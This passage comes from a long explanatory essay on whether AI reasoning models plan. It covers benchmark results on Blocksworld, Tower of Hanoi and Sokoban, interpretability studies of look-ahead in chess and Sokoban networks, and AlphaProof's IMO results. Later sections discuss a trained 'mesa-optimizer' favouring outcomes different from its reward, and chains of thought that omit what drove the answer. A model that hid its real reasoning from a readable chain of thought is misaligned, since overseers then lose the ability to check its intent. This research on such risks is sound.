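o1-preview did much worse on longer plans. It solved 23.6 per cent of 110 ordinary problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which take at least 20 steps, and most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28. It also had trouble recognizing impossible tasks. When the researchers added a contradictory condition to 100 of the small problems, the model called 27 of them unsolvable and produced full plans, necessarily wrong, for 54.

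*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a second kind of problem, about moving goods. On these problems, o1-preview's success rate fell from 94 to 52 per cent when the names were disguised. The smaller o1-mini solved 56.6 per cent of the ordinary block problems but only 3.5 per cent of those with random strings for names. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved every problem in these comparisons in a fraction of a second each, while o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds on ordinary problems and 111 seconds on those with random strings.

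o1-preview was not searching exhaustively, because an exhaustive search would not have been misled by names and would have detected the impossible problems. But the critics never said that a planner must search exhaustively. People would also find "feast d from c" harder to work with than "take d off c", yet they can plan. Even Valmeekam and colleagues, in 2024, described earlier language models as approximate retrievers but o1 as an approximate reasoner. They guessed that o1 might work like AlphaGo, with pieces of reasoning in place of moves.

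### Has the gap closed?

Those scores are two years old, and some newer models get close to full marks on the original test. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 per cent, without any help, on four sets of PlanBench problems that include Mystery Blocksworld. Not every new model does this well unaided. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the four sets when it used the paper's method, which has the model write a formal description of the problem, but it did much worse on its own.

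A harder test shows the gap better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. Disguised versions of the tasks replaced all names with random strings.

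| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | none |

The gap has almost closed for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat Scorpion Maidu, one of the competition's winners, on tasks with ordinary names. The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. The planners were allowed 30 minutes and one processor core per task, though they typically needed only seconds, while the language models ran on large clusters of graphics processors.

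Recognizing familiar domains can't account for most of the model's success on the disguised tasks. Its chain of thought shows that it consistently recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, and never recognized the other four. If recognition explained its success, the disguise should have hurt its performance much more in the second group. Instead, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't.

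A valid plan doesn't prove that the model searched for it. Corrêa and colleagues report that in Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks from the bottom up. This recipe works for any number of blocks and never requires comparing options. Language models also did especially well in two domains with repetitive patterns of action. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30.

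Sokoban is a better test of search, because pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable several moves before that becomes obvious. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. When the tasks were disguised with random strings, Gemini solved 14. It seems to be excellent at carrying out set procedures but only moderately good at searching. Still, its success on 14 disguised tasks is hard to explain without some ability to foresee where a move will lead.

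### Tower of Hanoi

In the most widely reported sceptical paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles of adjustable size, including Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

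Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at 5 disks. The reasoning models began to fail almost every time at around 8 disks, and something similar happened at some size in every puzzle. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. They failed at about the same size even when they were given the algorithm and only had to follow it.

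Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that much of the failure came from the design of the experiment. In one of the other puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own is present. Shojaee and colleagues counted models as failing on versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen argued, models stop early because a complete list of moves would be too long, and one wrote that it was stopping for this reason. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one with very high accuracy.

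Lawsen was right about the river puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger ones from their revised version. His argument about length is less convincing. At his own estimate of 10 tokens per move, the answer for 8 disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models were allowed 64,000. The answer would not exceed that limit until 13 disks, which need about 82,000. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models misjudge how many tokens they have. But Shojaee and colleagues report that with 8 disks the first wrong move comes at around move 40, so the typical failure was a mistake in the middle of a list, not a decision to leave it unfinished. The program is a textbook exercise that the models had probably seen many times, and Lawsen ran too few trials to measure their accuracy reliably.

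Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time, starting from the position the model had reached. It still failed at around 8 disks. But in the river puzzle it reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four, making up to 200 correct moves. It had the most trouble with only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

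The results on the two puzzles therefore have different explanations. With a small boat, the model has to search for one of the few solutions instead of repeating the simple routine that a large boat allows, so its difficulty with small-boat puzzles is evidence of weak search. The Tower of Hanoi has a known procedure, so it tests whether a model can carry out hundreds of steps without an error, which has little to do with planning in the critics' sense.

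Even the sudden collapse may not mean much. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles. They too found that accuracy fell abruptly beyond a certain size, often by more than 50 per cent. They take an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching, on the ground that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually. But they also give a formula that predicts an abrupt fall for any system that makes occasional mistakes. If each move is right with probability p, then

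chance of a correct solution ≈ p^(number of moves)

A system that makes each move in the Tower of Hanoi correctly with probability 0.99 has a 73 per cent chance of completing the shortest solution without an error for 5 disks, 8 per cent for 8 disks and 0.003 per cent for 10. With probability 0.999, the chances are 97, 77 and 36 per cent. The first system seems to collapse and the second doesn't, though both follow the same method and differ only in how often they make mistakes.

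The formula is too simple for the real models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12, so its error rate was not constant. Shojaee and colleagues are right to find that strange in a system supposed to be following an algorithm.

A system that makes mistakes over many steps can also use a computer to keep track of its work. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), frontier models still failed on problems with many dependent steps when they worked unaided, but failed much less often when they could write and run code. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools, comparing them to software that does a student's integrals in an exam. Excluding tools makes sense for measuring unaided reasoning, but the critics warned about what a system can bring about, and developers already give reasoning models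 a command line.

The shrinking chains of thought more seriously challenged the idea that thinking time works like MuZero's search depth. If a model's chain of thought gets shorter when a problem gets harder, its operators can't make it search deeper just by allowing more tokens. Newer models may not have this weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more on Corrêa and colleagues' disguised tasks than on the ordinary ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

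### Does reinforcement learning add any ability?

The sceptics also argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, and doesn't teach it to plan. This argument would apply even to a model that solves every puzzle. Kambhampati and colleagues describe training as a process that builds a verifier's verdicts on the model's attempts into the model itself. Because DeepSeek's method gives every token in an answer the same credit, they consider it close to having the model imitate its own successful attempts.

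Researchers examine this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If p is the chance for a single answer and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt. With 256 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4 per cent. A single-attempt score can therefore miss an ability that the model rarely uses.

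*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yue, Chen and colleagues, began the dispute. According to Shojaee and colleagues' summary, models with and without reasoning training converge to the same pass@k, so the trained model loses its advantage if the other model has enough attempts.

The curves can even cross. In an invented example, an untrained model has a 2 per cent chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems. After training, the model always solves 80 of them and never solves the other 20, perhaps because training favoured the methods that work on the 80 until the model stopped using the rarer ones that the 20 need. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 80 per cent and the untrained one 2 per cent. Further attempts don't improve the trained model's score, but the untrained model overtakes it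 at the 80th attempt and reaches 99.4 per cent by the 256th. A crossing like this would mean that training had narrowed the range of problems the model can solve while making it far more reliable on those it still solves.

Shojaee and colleagues compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying network, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its written reasoning, giving both models in each pair the same total number of tokens. On MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems, the two models in each pair scored about the same. The reasoning versions did better on the 2024 AIME, and their lead was larger on the 2025 one. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the larger lead. The older problems may have leaked into the training data, which would help a model that samples many answers without reasoning much. On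 the four puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the others at small sizes, fell behind at medium sizes, and failed like the others at large ones.

The results on the medium-sized puzzles count against the view that more attempts can always replace reasoning training, though even more attempts might still have closed the gap. The Claude comparison also tests what the written reasoning adds, which is a different question from what reinforcement learning adds.

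Counting only final answers also allows lucky guesses to count as successes. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guesses at random has a 23 per cent chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. A model that can rule out most of the numbers will do much better without knowing how to solve the problem. A fair comparison at large k would have to score the reasoning as well as the answer. In the Arizona group's question-answering experiments, models often gave a correct final answer after incorrect intermediate steps.

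The sceptics' description of training is true in one sense, since GRPO learns nothing when every sampled answer fails. At a success rate of 2 per cent, a group of 16 answers, the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, contains at least one correct answer only 28 per cent of the time. But this limits a single step of training, not the whole run. Once a model has become reliable on moderately hard problems, it may begin to succeed occasionally on harder ones and learn from them. AlphaGo Zero improved far beyond its starting point in this way, though it used tree search to find better moves and R1-Zero did not.

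Such a process must depend heavily on what the model can do at the start. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues investigated which habits help. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the team identified habits such as backtracking and checking from what models wrote, then tried to instil them with examples to improve performance. Kambhampati and colleagues object that text that looks like backtracking may not reflect actual backtracking. The swapped search records partly support this objection, because the models benefited from search-like text unrelated to the maze they were solving. An improvement after training on examples of backtracking therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to backtrack. Researchers would also need to check whether it returns to an earlier step when, and only when, it has made a mistake.

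Making rare successes common can be a major change. In a task of 100 steps where one wrong step ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99 per cent, it succeeds in more than a third of attempts. A sceptic could truthfully say that training only made a familiar move somewhat more likely at each step, but it also turned a practically useless system into a useful one.

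Sampling also requires a way to recognize the right answer. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, report that other ways of using computation at test time can do as well as o1 for the same price. This is useful for block stacking, where a program can check every plan. It is less useful for an open conjecture, where someone would have to read 38,000 long arguments. And an agent that deletes the wrong file can't undo the deletion by drawing another sample.

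Ngo said he would be less optimistic if language models needed complex reinforcement learning environments to learn to reason. If the sceptics are right about training, the models do not need such environments. A model that produces correct reasoning once in 50 attempts before reinforcement learning has learned it mainly from human text, so its methods are more likely to be ones that people recognize. That would be some reassurance about where its plans come from, but not about how reliably it could carry them out after training.

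## Evidence from inside the networks

Both sides have mostly judged reasoning models by their answers and written reasoning, which can't settle whether a network plans. Some researchers have therefore studied *activations*, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. Most of the detailed work is on game-playing networks, which are far smaller than any reasoning model.

Three findings would together be good evidence of planning inside a network:

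- *Representation*: the activations contain a step that the system has not yet taken.
- *Influence*: altering that representation changes what the system does now.
- *Comparison*: the network represents several possible courses and chooses between them by where they lead.

Representation and influence together amount to look-ahead. Outcome-directed planning also needs comparison.

To test for representation, researchers usually train a *probe*, a very simple program that tries to predict something, such as a later move in a game, from the activations alone. If it does much better than a probe on an untrained network, training has put the information there, but the network may still not use it. A probe might guess where a knight will go from activations that record only where it could go. To test for influence, researchers have to intervene by deleting or replacing some activations while the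 network runs, then checking whether its output changes as expected if the supposed plan guides it.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program built like AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the program's network alone, without the tree search. The network is at least as strong as the chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and the researchers guessed that it would store a future move on the square where the piece would land.

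The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves but a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move only makes sense if the player has foreseen the rook move, so if Leela looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

To test this, the researchers made a slightly different version of each position, for example by removing one piece, so that Leela preferred another move. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations on a single square, in a single layer, with those from the altered position. They measured the effect in log odds:

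log odds of a move = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that Leela gives it

Replacing the activations on the square of the later move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. When the researchers did the same to squares that had no obvious part in the puzzle, even the replacement with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

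The researchers also found a part of the network that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the present one. Deleting that link, which is one number among about 1.5 million of its kind, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe correctly predicted the player's move after the present one 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy.

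This is strong evidence that Leela represents future moves and that these representations influence its choice of move, at least in puzzles selected because they seemed to need look-ahead. In 83 per cent of these puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the first piece landed, usually by capturing it. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares lines of play.

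Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether Leela weighs alternative lines by where they lead. He used 609 puzzles with two good first moves between which Leela was about evenly divided. Interfering with the square of a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to begin the other, as it should if Leela compares lines in this way. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the probe used to detect them was much less accurate that far ahead. He says he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

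Even when look-ahead takes place, it doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", to find out whether the look-ahead fails or is overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, it is overridden by learned priors, which are roughly the network's general tendency to favor moves that are usually good.

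### Plans in a Sokoban player

Leela's network learned from games played by an earlier version that used tree search, so it may have inherited its look-ahead from a program that people wrote. A network that plays Sokoban is a closer parallel to R1-Zero, because it learned only from rewards. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) gave it neither the rules of the game nor a search program. The network has a memory laid out like the board, which it updates three times before each move.

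After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of the standard test levels. When the researchers made it wait for up to ten steps before its first move, while it kept computing, its results on harder levels improved by about 5 per cent. A planner should benefit from extra thinking time. But Guez and colleagues deliberately judged the network by its behaviour, so they could not rule out some other process with the same effect.

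In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained two probes on the internal activations of a network of this type. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, and the other predicted the side from which the player would next enter it. When they drew these predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

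The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added a pattern meaning "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The player then took the long route itself in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, and pushed a box along it in 56 to 81 per cent, depending on the layer they altered. Random patterns of the same strength worked in only 4 to 34 per cent of cases.

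The evidence that this network evaluates its plans is weaker because it consists of examples. In one, the arrows first trace an obvious route for a box. Because that route is blocked, they change to a longer one before the player has committed to a route. The routes also became more accurate as the network had more time to compute.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They also found that the player sometimes walks in circles before a push that it can't undo. Its plan changes 60 per cent faster during these walks than at other times, so the network seems to have learned to use them to gain time for planning. But they found no sign that it holds several complete plans at once and assigns a value to each, and they concluded, with low confidence, that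 it does not search in that sense.

A later study explains how the network chooses. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the method in the network's weights, the fixed numbers that training adjusts. It works in four stages:

1. The network marks possible first pushes next to each box and possible last pushes next to each target.
2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet.
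3. A wall or other obstacle produces a negative value, which spreads back along the route and erases it. The network can then develop another route.
4. Where two routes for the same box compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

The researchers tested the last stage on a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared at first, and one soon eliminated the other. When the researchers cut the connections through which the routes compete, both remained active. They also made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. Although the network had trained only on boards 10 squares wide, it then solved a level 40 squares wide, which it couldn't have done by relying on memorized positions.

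The network therefore compares routes, but without giving each one a single overall score. A route gains support when it connects a box to a target and loses support when it runs into a wall, but the network usually chooses the route that connects first, which is why it favors short routes. Although its training reward included a small penalty for every step, the activations for a route don't record its length. The researchers used this to make the player choose the longer of two routes.

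Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found an agentic "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. In this case, reinforcement learning on results alone produced a planner, as Yudkowsky and Soares say it can. The planner favours slightly different outcomes from those the training rewarded, which is a harmless instance of what Soares warned about, but all the outcomes it favours are arrangements of boxes on a board.

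### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence from a language model concerns poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Activations for "rabbit" and "habit" had already appeared at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activation, the model ended the second line with "habit" instead. When they inserted one for "green", which doesn't rhyme, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

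The model therefore represented the word in advance, and this changed the words before it as well as the ending. Claude 3.5 Haiku was not a reasoning model, so this kind of look-ahead doesn't depend on training a model to reason at length. The two candidates suggest some comparison, but a rhyme isn't an outcome in the critics' sense, and the experiment doesn't show that the model judged what would follow from each word. Taufeeque and colleagues add that explanations like Anthropic's hold only for the prompts tested, whereas an explanation based on a network's weights applies to every input.

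The equivalent work on reasoning models is harder. In Sokoban, researchers can list every possible next push and watch which one the player makes. The next step in a proof may be a lemma that nobody has thought of, so researchers have no such list to train a probe on. They could look for something more general, such as a sign that the model is about to abandon its approach, and suppress that sign to see whether the model continues with the approach. Whether modern AI agents internally optimize for a goal was still unresolved in 2025, according to Taufeeque and colleagues.

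| Study | Representation | Influence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues (Sokoban) | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Jenner and colleagues (chess) | yes | yes | not tested |
| Cruz (chess) | yes | yes | some evidence |
| Bush and colleagues (Sokoban) | yes | yes | examples only |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 (Sokoban) | yes | yes | not found |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 (Sokoban) | yes | yes | yes, between routes |
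| Lindsey and colleagues (rhyme) | yes | yes | two candidates, but no judging of outcomes shown |

Each of these results comes from one narrow task. None of the experiments tested for goals about the world beyond that task, so the results are not evidence of such goals.

### Whether the written reasoning does the work

A reasoning model could also keep its plan in its chain of thought, where people can read it. The test for influence is then whether the answer depends on the text. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, the researchers cut a chain of thought short after each token and made the model answer at once. They compared p(k), the probability of its eventual answer after k tokens, with p(T), the probability after all T tokens:

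causal importance = average over k of the distance between p(k) and p(T)

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model ends up certain of its answer. If it was already certain before it wrote anything, every distance is 0, and so is the score. If it gave the answer a 10 per cent chance throughout the first half of the text and was certain throughout the second, the distance is 0.76 in the first half and 0 in the second, and the score is 0.38.

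A second measure, sufficiency, is whether the chain of thought contains enough for another model to reach the answer. The researchers removed the answer from the chain of thought and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. The text counts as sufficient if that model gives the same answer both times.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, models trained to answer without a chain of thought did about as well as models trained with one, or slightly better. On the other tasks, training with a chain of thought gave an average advantage of 18 percentage points.

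On the first group of tasks, then, the text had little or no effect on the answer. The answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote anything, and the text was at best a justification. But a low score doesn't always mean that the text was unimportant. The measure averages over the whole text, so a model that finds the answer early and uses the rest of the text to check it also scores low, even if the early part was essential.

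A high score also does not show that the text means what it seems to mean. The Arizona group's maze models showed that text can help produce an answer without describing how the model found it. Sufficiency is a lenient check on content, since a text can pass without containing every necessary step. *Outcome Rewards* cites several studies in which chains of thought left out information that had driven the answer.

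The problem isn't inherent in reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, the researchers first trained the model to imitate 64 worked explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini. After reinforcement learning, causal importance was around 0.4 instead of 0.05, and the model was more accurate. In another experiment, adding either measure to the reward generally raised both and left accuracy about the same.

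These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and they could solve many of the puzzles without writing anything. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points. This suggests that the text matters most when a model has learned to do something it could barely do before. The very long texts that GPT-5.5 Pro wrote in Huang's trials probably helped it reach its answers, because a network can do only a limited amount of computation before each token and has to keep its intermediate results somewhere.

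A chain of thought is less reliable evidence of what a model intends than of how it works through a long proof. The model probably has to write out the steps of a long proof, but a decision to take a shortcut may be simple enough to make without writing it down.

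## Olympiad mathematics and whether it needed an explicit search program

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a network plans internally. It is easier to establish whether a separate program directs the network's search, because the developers know, even if they don't always publish the answer. Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that a mathematician built on a network like GPT-3 would still need such a program, which he described as "some Alpha-Zero-like outer framework".

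The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, is a fair test. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants must write full proofs, so a lucky guess earns few points. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system that used a tree search descended from AlphaZero's scored at silver-medal level. In 2025 two language models scored at gold-medal level, and neither developer reported using a tree search.

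### How AlphaProof turns a proof into a game

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, the main part of the 2024 system. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A Lean user usually builds a proof from *tactics*, short commands that each advance the proof by one step. For example, to prove that some prime is larger than n, a user can apply a tactic that introduces p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. This p must be larger than n because no number from 2 to n divides n! + 1. Lean then adds p to the known facts and displays what the user still has to prove.

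AlphaProof treats this as a game for one player. The position is Lean's list of known facts and remaining goals, the moves are tactics, and Lean itself supplies the rules. A network with 3 billion parameters processes the position, proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search much like AlphaGo Zero's then decides which tactics to explore. To fit the estimate into the selection rule, the program converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

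Q = γ^(d − 1), where d is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a constant below 1

If γ were 0.9, Q would be 1 for a position one step from the end, 0.66 at five steps, and 0.39 at ten.

The researchers had to adapt the search because a program can list every legal move in a board game but not every possible tactic, which can be almost any line of text. The network generates a few tactics, Lean discards those that fail, and the network generates more at positions that the search visits repeatedly.

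A goal can also split into several parts that all need proof. Each tactic subtracts one point, and the score of a split goal is the score of its longest branch. Suppose one split leaves parts that need 3 and 12 tactics, and another leaves parts that need 7 and 8. Both need 15 in total, but their scores are −12 and −8, so AlphaProof learns to favour the more even split. When it explores a split goal, it prioritises the part that looks hardest.

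AlphaProof has no opponent, so it keeps a single search tree for the whole attempt and can return to any earlier position, whereas a Go program must commit to each move before its opponent replies.

### Training on 80 million problems

The researchers first trained AlphaProof's network much like a language model, to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. They then trained it to imitate 300,000 examples of tactics from human-written proofs. AlphaProof therefore comes close to the arrangement Yudkowsky described, a text-predicting network inside an AlphaZero-like program.

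Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language, and it produced some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations must have been wrong, since even the final translator got only 60 per cent of 50 representative olympiad problems right on its first try. But a mistranslated problem could still be used for training, because it is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean can check any proof or disproof it finds.

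Another program, the "matchmaker", chose which problems AlphaProof worked on. It gave priority to problems that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it allowed more search after each failure, up to a limit. Bostrom thought this kind of search management might lead a program to make plans about its own work, but the matchmaker did it with a few rules written by people. It did not predict what extra computers would achieve or look for ways to get them.

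The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. AlphaProof learned only from attempts that succeeded, and it needed less and less search as its network improved. The final version solved about 30 per cent of past IMO problems with only 300 rounds of search. Earlier versions could not solve that many even with vastly more search. The network had learned to do part of what search did before, as had the chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues built.

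### What more computation bought

After training, operators can give AlphaProof a larger tree search. For the hardest problems, they can also train it further on the specific problem. A language model first generates hundreds of thousands of variants over several rounds of refinement, including special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous questions. AlphaProof then repeats its reinforcement learning on these variants and the original. It can't learn from a problem it never solves, but by solving an easier variant it may learn a method that works on the original.

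Hubert and colleagues measured both techniques on past IMO problems, leaving out geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates:

| Computation per problem | Technique | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | tree search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | tree search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
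| 500 TPU-days | training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing the compute budget 360,000-fold, from the smallest to the largest, raised the score on IMO problems by 25 points, or roughly 4 or 5 points for each tenfold increase. Adding computation is therefore a very inefficient substitute for a better network.

Explicit search still seems to have helped greatly with formal proofs at the time. Two other provers from 2025, Kimina-Prover Preview and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, have a language model write explanations and Lean code together. They solved 1.6 and 5.3 per cent of the same Putnam problems, respectively, a far smaller share than AlphaProof solved in two minutes on one chip. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tree search, because AlphaProof also had an enormous amount of training and nobody knows how much computation the other two used.

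### The 2024 olympiad

At the 2024 olympiad, experts translated five of the six problems into Lean by hand. Four of those five required an answer as well as a proof, such as all the functions with a certain property, so Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones and then worked on the rest.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, after training on variants of each for two to three days. These included the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem. AlphaGeometry 2, a specialized DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem, which Lean's library was not equipped to handle. The four solutions earned 28 of 42 points, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

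Until then, Yudkowsky's prediction looked right. AlphaProof's design also resembles that of the "shallow" prover he had described to Ngo, though a few teenagers could solve the problems it solved. When it announced the result, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that AI systems still struggled with general mathematics problems because of limited reasoning skills and training data.

### Gold in ordinary language

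A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it worked from the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. The olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score and called the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

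OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental reasoning model. According to The Himalaya Times (2025), three former IMO medallists independently graded each of its proofs, so the result doesn't have the olympiad's endorsement. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who wrote that the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet. OpenAI also said it hadn't built the model specifically for the contest.

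Few people had expected a language model to win IMO gold so soon. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* notes that only a month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had doubted that a language model could solve IMO problems in real time. Hubert and colleagues' own November 2025 paper still describes the olympiad as so far out of reach for language models.

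*Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that also performed at gold-medal level on that year's olympiad problems, using explicit proof search. It proposes lemmas in ordinary language, translates them into Lean and completes the proofs with a search algorithm. Tree search was therefore still a good way to solve olympiad problems, but apparently no longer the only one.

### What the laboratories disclosed

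Neither laboratory published its full method. Luong and Lockhart describe "parallel thinking", in which the system explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before it answers, instead of following a single chain of thought. DeepMind also trained the model further with reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, and gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints about the IMO. The announcement doesn't give the number of parallel lines, how the system combined them, or the total computation.

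The collection and the hints were probably not essential. According to The Decoder, the DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said that a Deep Think system gets the same score without access to IMO problems or IMO instructions. It is still unclear how much the parallel thinking contributed. The standard version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which Deep Think runs, scored 31.5 per cent on the same problems, compared with 83 per cent for the gold-level system. But the gold-level system also had the extra training and more time to think, and DeepMind has published no run with a single chain of thought.

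Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* gives reason to think that making several attempts was important. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro fully solved one of the olympiad's moderately difficult problems in the best of four attempts. The essay's author noticed in March that models such as o3-mini already had much of the "raw material" for solving many problems of this kind, and sees Deep Think's results as realizing that potential. If so, part of the improvement was in reliability, which a system can gain by trying several times and keeping the best result.

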